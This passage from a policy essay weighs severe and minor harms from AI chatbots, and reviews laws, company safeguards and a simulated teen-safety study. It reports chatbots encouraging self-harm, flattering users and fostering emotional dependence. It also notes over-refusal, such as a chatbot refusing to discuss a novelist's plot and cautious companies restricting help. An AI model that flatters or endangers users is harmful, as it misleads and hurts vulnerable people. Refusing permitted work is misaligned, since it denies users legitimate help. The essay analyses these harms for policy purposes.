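Severe cases are also easier to trace to something a company can fix. A chat log may show a chatbot encouraging a user to harm himself. The log doesn't prove that he would otherwise have been safe, but the company can turn the conversation into a test and train the next model to pass it. OpenAI's improvement from 40% to 92% took only a few months. But no log shows when the clerk became slower, and what the company should change is not obvious.

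Many of the people at risk of severe harm can't protect themselves, because they are children or are already losing touch with reality. The clerk can decide to start checking her summaries again, but the man who thinks he has overturned physics doesn't think his ideas need checking.

Acting on weak evidence about small effects could also take away real benefits. If a government had banned chatbots from mathematics lessons after the Turkish school trial, its students would have missed gains like those in Sierra Leone. Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an early version of New York's bill would cover homework tools, language-learning apps and accessibility software. The council represents employers, some of which sell or use such tools, but its point about scope was reasonable. The State Senate first considered a bill about AI chatbots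 in general, and the final one covers only AI "companions".

These arguments support adopting cheap safeguards against severe harm now. They give less reason to ignore minor effects on children. The evidence of lost learning is strongest for students, who can't protect themselves from it any better than they can from a crisis.

### What current rules and company measures cover

The table sorts the main measures by the harms they address.

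| Measure | Timing | Main provisions | Addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Suicide protocol for all users; break reminders for known minors | Mostly severe cases |
| California, Adam's Law | Signed September 2026; most duties start July 2027 | Crisis protocol, time limits and less flattery for children | Both, for children |
| New York, first companion law | In force since November 2025 | Crisis referrals; reminders that the chatbot is not human | Mostly severe cases |
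| New York, law for minors | Signed October 2026; starts January 2027 | Bans 12 kinds of feature, including flattery and encouraging self-harm | Both, for minors |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened September 2025 | Orders seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and profit from engagement | Both, mainly for minors |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025 | Risk assessment and monitoring for the most capable models | Severe and large-scale harm |
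| China, rules on human-like AI | Draft published December 2025 | Human takeover in a suicide crisis; two-hour break reminders; limits on emotional dependence | Both |
| OpenAI's measures | Introduced in 2025 | Better crisis responses, parental controls, break reminders and a study mode | Both |
| Anthropic's measures | Introduced in 2025 | Crisis detection, less sycophancy and a learning mode | Both |

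Severe cases have also led to rules about minor effects. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the text of Adam's Law, which requires companies to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery" and against encouraging children to rely on a chatbot for emotional support. By default, the law limits a child's use of a companion chatbot to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. These rules weaken the claim that attention to tragedies leaves minor harms unaddressed, at least for belief drift and dependence among children.

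Skill atrophy and reduced deliberation get much less attention. None of the state laws in the table requires a company to test what users can do unaided. Adam's Law doesn't cover the clerk because she is an adult and because it exempts employers that provide a chatbot to their staff. It also exempts colleges that provide one only for education. SB 243 exempts bots used only for tasks such as customer service and productivity. According to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, some general-purpose chatbots probably count as companions in California because the definition depends on whether a system can meet social needs and sustain a relationship.

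Adam's Law also requires companies to assess risks before they release a chatbot, but the only psychological harms it covers are severe ones. Companies must limit flattery, but they don't have to find out whether doing so improves children's beliefs or friendships. The required audits won't measure this either, because they check whether companies comply.

Legislators have sometimes narrowed a measure for all users to cover only minors. In July 2025, a California State Assembly analysis described a version of SB 243 that would have required reminders to all users, at least every three hours, that the chatbot was not human. The enacted law requires those reminders, along with a suggestion to take a break, only for users the company knows are minors. These duties appear to lapse in January 2027, six months before most of their replacements begin. New York's first AI companion law, however,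 requires a reminder every three hours for users of any age (New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025)).

The EU code covers manipulation in the sense of strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among powerful decision-makers. A chatbot's slight flattery of everyone is not strategic in this sense. Companies that follow the code must monitor their models after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it specifies no method for analysing what they find.

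### Measures for everyone

Of the universal measures, making chatbots less sycophantic has the strongest case, because sycophancy may contribute to both minor and severe harms. The benefit for an average user may be small, like the effects in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial. Many users prefer a flattering chatbot, so a company that reduces flattery may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule covering every company would remove that disadvantage.

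Anthropic calls reducing sycophancy "necessary but not sufficient". In the conversations it studied, users often asked Claude what to do or had it write a personal message for them, and Claude obliged. A chatbot could do both without flattery. Anthropic adds that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests studying users over longer periods and teaching people to notice when they are handing over their judgement.

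Tutoring modes address the loss of skill more directly. Hints worked in the Turkish trial, but the researchers chose which chatbot each student used. When a company offers a tutoring mode as an option, the students who most want to copy answers can leave it off. Making it the default would reach more of them, but it would also annoy people who already know the subject or just need the answer.

Break reminders probably do little for either the students or the clerk. The loss in the fraction experiments appeared after about 15 minutes, so neither a three-hour reminder nor the one-hour limit in Adam's Law would have prevented it. Break reminders are better suited to the man with the energy source, who talks to his chatbot through the night.

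Users might ignore reminders. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied a gambling website that started showing players a message after 1,000 consecutive slot machine games. Nine times as many players stopped at that point as before, but they were still only about 1% of those who saw the message. Reminders that a chatbot is not human may have even less effect, since affirmation swayed Cheng and colleagues' participants whether they were told it came from a human or an AI.

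### Measures for people at risk

Crisis detectors raise many false alarms, for the same reason that OpenAI's system for spotting psychosis does. If a detector catches 90% of the 1,500 users in a million who show signs of suicidal planning, but wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else (about 5,000 people), only about one alert in five will be right.

Whether a false alarm matters depends on the response it triggers. Someone who sees an unnecessary helpline number loses a few seconds. A novelist whose chatbot refuses to discuss a character's suicide loses more, and a teenager may lose their parents' trust if the parents receive a mistaken warning.

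If there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, Adam's Law requires the company either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher writes that the law will require companies to alert parents, but the text lets them offer the crisis line instead. The choice is useful because teenagers often fear that confiding in a professional will lead to a call to their parents (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *SAFE-Teen*). If they fear the same from a chatbot, they may stop telling it when they are in danger.

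Mock and colleagues also tested whether telling a chatbot that it is talking to a teenager makes it safer. They ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. Clinicians wrote the scenarios, one AI model played the teenager, and another judged the replies. In some conversations, the chatbot received a hidden instruction that gave the user's age and asked it to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence.

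| Type of failure | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All safety criteria combined | 43% | 25% |
| Fostering emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Responding poorly to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding poorly to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The total improved greatly, but responses to the most dangerous situations did not. A regulator who looked only at the total would miss this, just as one who looked only at crisis tests would miss a loss of skill. No real teenagers took part, and companies' own apps may have safeguards that the tested versions lacked. The failure rates also don't show whether the instruction made chatbots turn away teenagers with harmless questions.

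Adam's Law explicitly allows chatbots to give children suitable information about abuse, neglect and bullying, which guards against one kind of needless refusal. New York's law may be harder to apply. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst whom Levy quotes, says several of its categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A cautious company might respond by making its chatbot less helpful or excluding minors altogether. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2025 partly because he thought its restrictions might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

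Another drawback of age limits is that companies must estimate everyone's age to apply them. Under Adam's Law, they can rely on the age that a phone's operating system reports. For users who arrive through a web browser, they may need a face scan or an identity document, according to Eichen and Leong's account of the proposed regulations. A company that chooses not to check must treat all its users as children, so a rule for minors could reduce flattery for adults too.

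Age limits don't protect a 35-year-old with delusions, and screening for earlier psychosis would also miss him if this is his first episode.

### What alcohol and gambling policy did to heavy users

Universal measures might prevent severe cases without the need to identify who is at risk. Alcohol and gambling researchers call the underlying idea the total consumption model, which predicts that when a population drinks or gambles less on average, fewer people suffer serious harm.

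Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow (2023) reviewed the evidence on gambling in *Gambling consumption and harm*. When Norway stopped slot machines from accepting banknotes, teenagers gambled less often and fewer of them had gambling problems. Australian studies found more problem gambling in places where people spent more on gambling machines. The reviewers consider the model plausible but the evidence thin, since only four publications tested it directly, and one of those was a review that included the other three.

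Part of this pattern is automatic, as it was in Rose's data. In one study, the 4.2% of gamblers who spent the most accounted for half of all spending, so the total can hardly fall much unless that group spends less.

A universal measure is most useful if the risk of harm rises steadily with use. If the risk stays low until use becomes extreme, concentrating on the heaviest users makes more sense. Most of the gambling studies that Kesaite and colleagues reviewed found the second pattern, but many had grouped people into unequal categories. Suppose people who gamble 1, 4 and 30 days a month have a 1%, 4% and 30% risk of harm. The risk rises by the same amount with each extra day, but a graph that spaces the three groups evenly will seem to show a sudden jump among daily gamblers. The two studies that avoided this problem found that risk rose steadily or rose fastest at low levels of gambling.

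Minimum alcohol pricing in Scotland shows how a universal measure can help many heavy users and still fail the most dependent. In 2018 Scotland set a minimum price of 50 pence per unit of alcohol. *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations in Scotland* (Wyper et al., 2023) estimated that the policy reduced deaths caused entirely by alcohol by 13.4%. But Public Health Scotland's evaluation found little evidence that people with alcohol dependence drank less, and some on low incomes cut back on food to pay for drink. Both findings can be true if the people who drank less were heavy but not dependent drinkers.

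We don't yet have a measure of chatbot use that tracks harm the way units of alcohol do for drinking. Two hours of practising fractions with hints may help a child, while ten minutes of confident praise at the wrong moment may seriously harm a man who hasn't been sleeping. The case for limiting total time is therefore weaker than the case for limiting particular chatbot behaviour, such as flattery. A policy that applies to all users could also backfire for the heaviest users, who might switch to a more flattering chatbot when theirs starts to disagree.

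### Choosing between a crisis safeguard and a new default

Suppose a chatbot company has 10 million users and can fund only one safety project this year. At the invented rates in the worked example for a million users, its chatbot causes its 10 million users to lose 2,000 years of healthy life a year through minor harm, 250 through severe illness and 400 through ten deaths.

One project is a crisis safeguard that detects suicidal users and connects them to a helpline. The other changes the chatbot's default so that it gives a hint before an answer when someone seems to be practising a skill. The effects in the table are assumptions.

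| | Crisis safeguard | New default |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Prevents 3 of the 10 deaths | Prevents 10% of minor harm |
| Healthy life saved | 120 years | 200 years |
| Side effect | 2.6 million needless helpline messages | One extra hour of effort per user |
| Users' time taken | Less than 1 year in total | About 1,140 years in total |

The new default saves 200 years of healthy life, or about 10 minutes per user. That favors the new default if the company counts only the years saved, but small burdens on many people add up just as small harms do. If users consider an extra hour of effort worse than losing 10 minutes of healthy life, the new default does more harm than good. The needless helpline messages hardly matter, at 10 seconds each.

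The most important missing number is the share of minor harm that the new default would prevent over a year of ordinary use, which no study has measured. Even if we ignore the extra effort, the default has to prevent more than 6% of that harm to save more than the 120 years the safeguard would save. The figure could be close to zero, because users may keep demanding the answer until they get it, or far above 10%, as the Turkish trial suggests.

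This number matters less to someone who gives severe harm priority. If severe harm counts five times as much, the safeguard's 120 years count as 600, and the default would have to prevent more than 30% of minor harm. If no number of minor harms can outweigh a death, the default would be the better choice only if it also prevented severe cases. It would have to prevent nearly half of the severe illness to match the safeguard's 120 years, which is implausible for a change that mainly gives people hints.

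The company could build the safeguard now and test the default on some of its users. If the present chatbot lowers unaided skill by 0.2 standard deviations and the new default removes a tenth of that loss, the two groups will differ by 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that difference would take about 39,000 people in each group, far more than most university researchers could recruit but less than 1% of the company's users.
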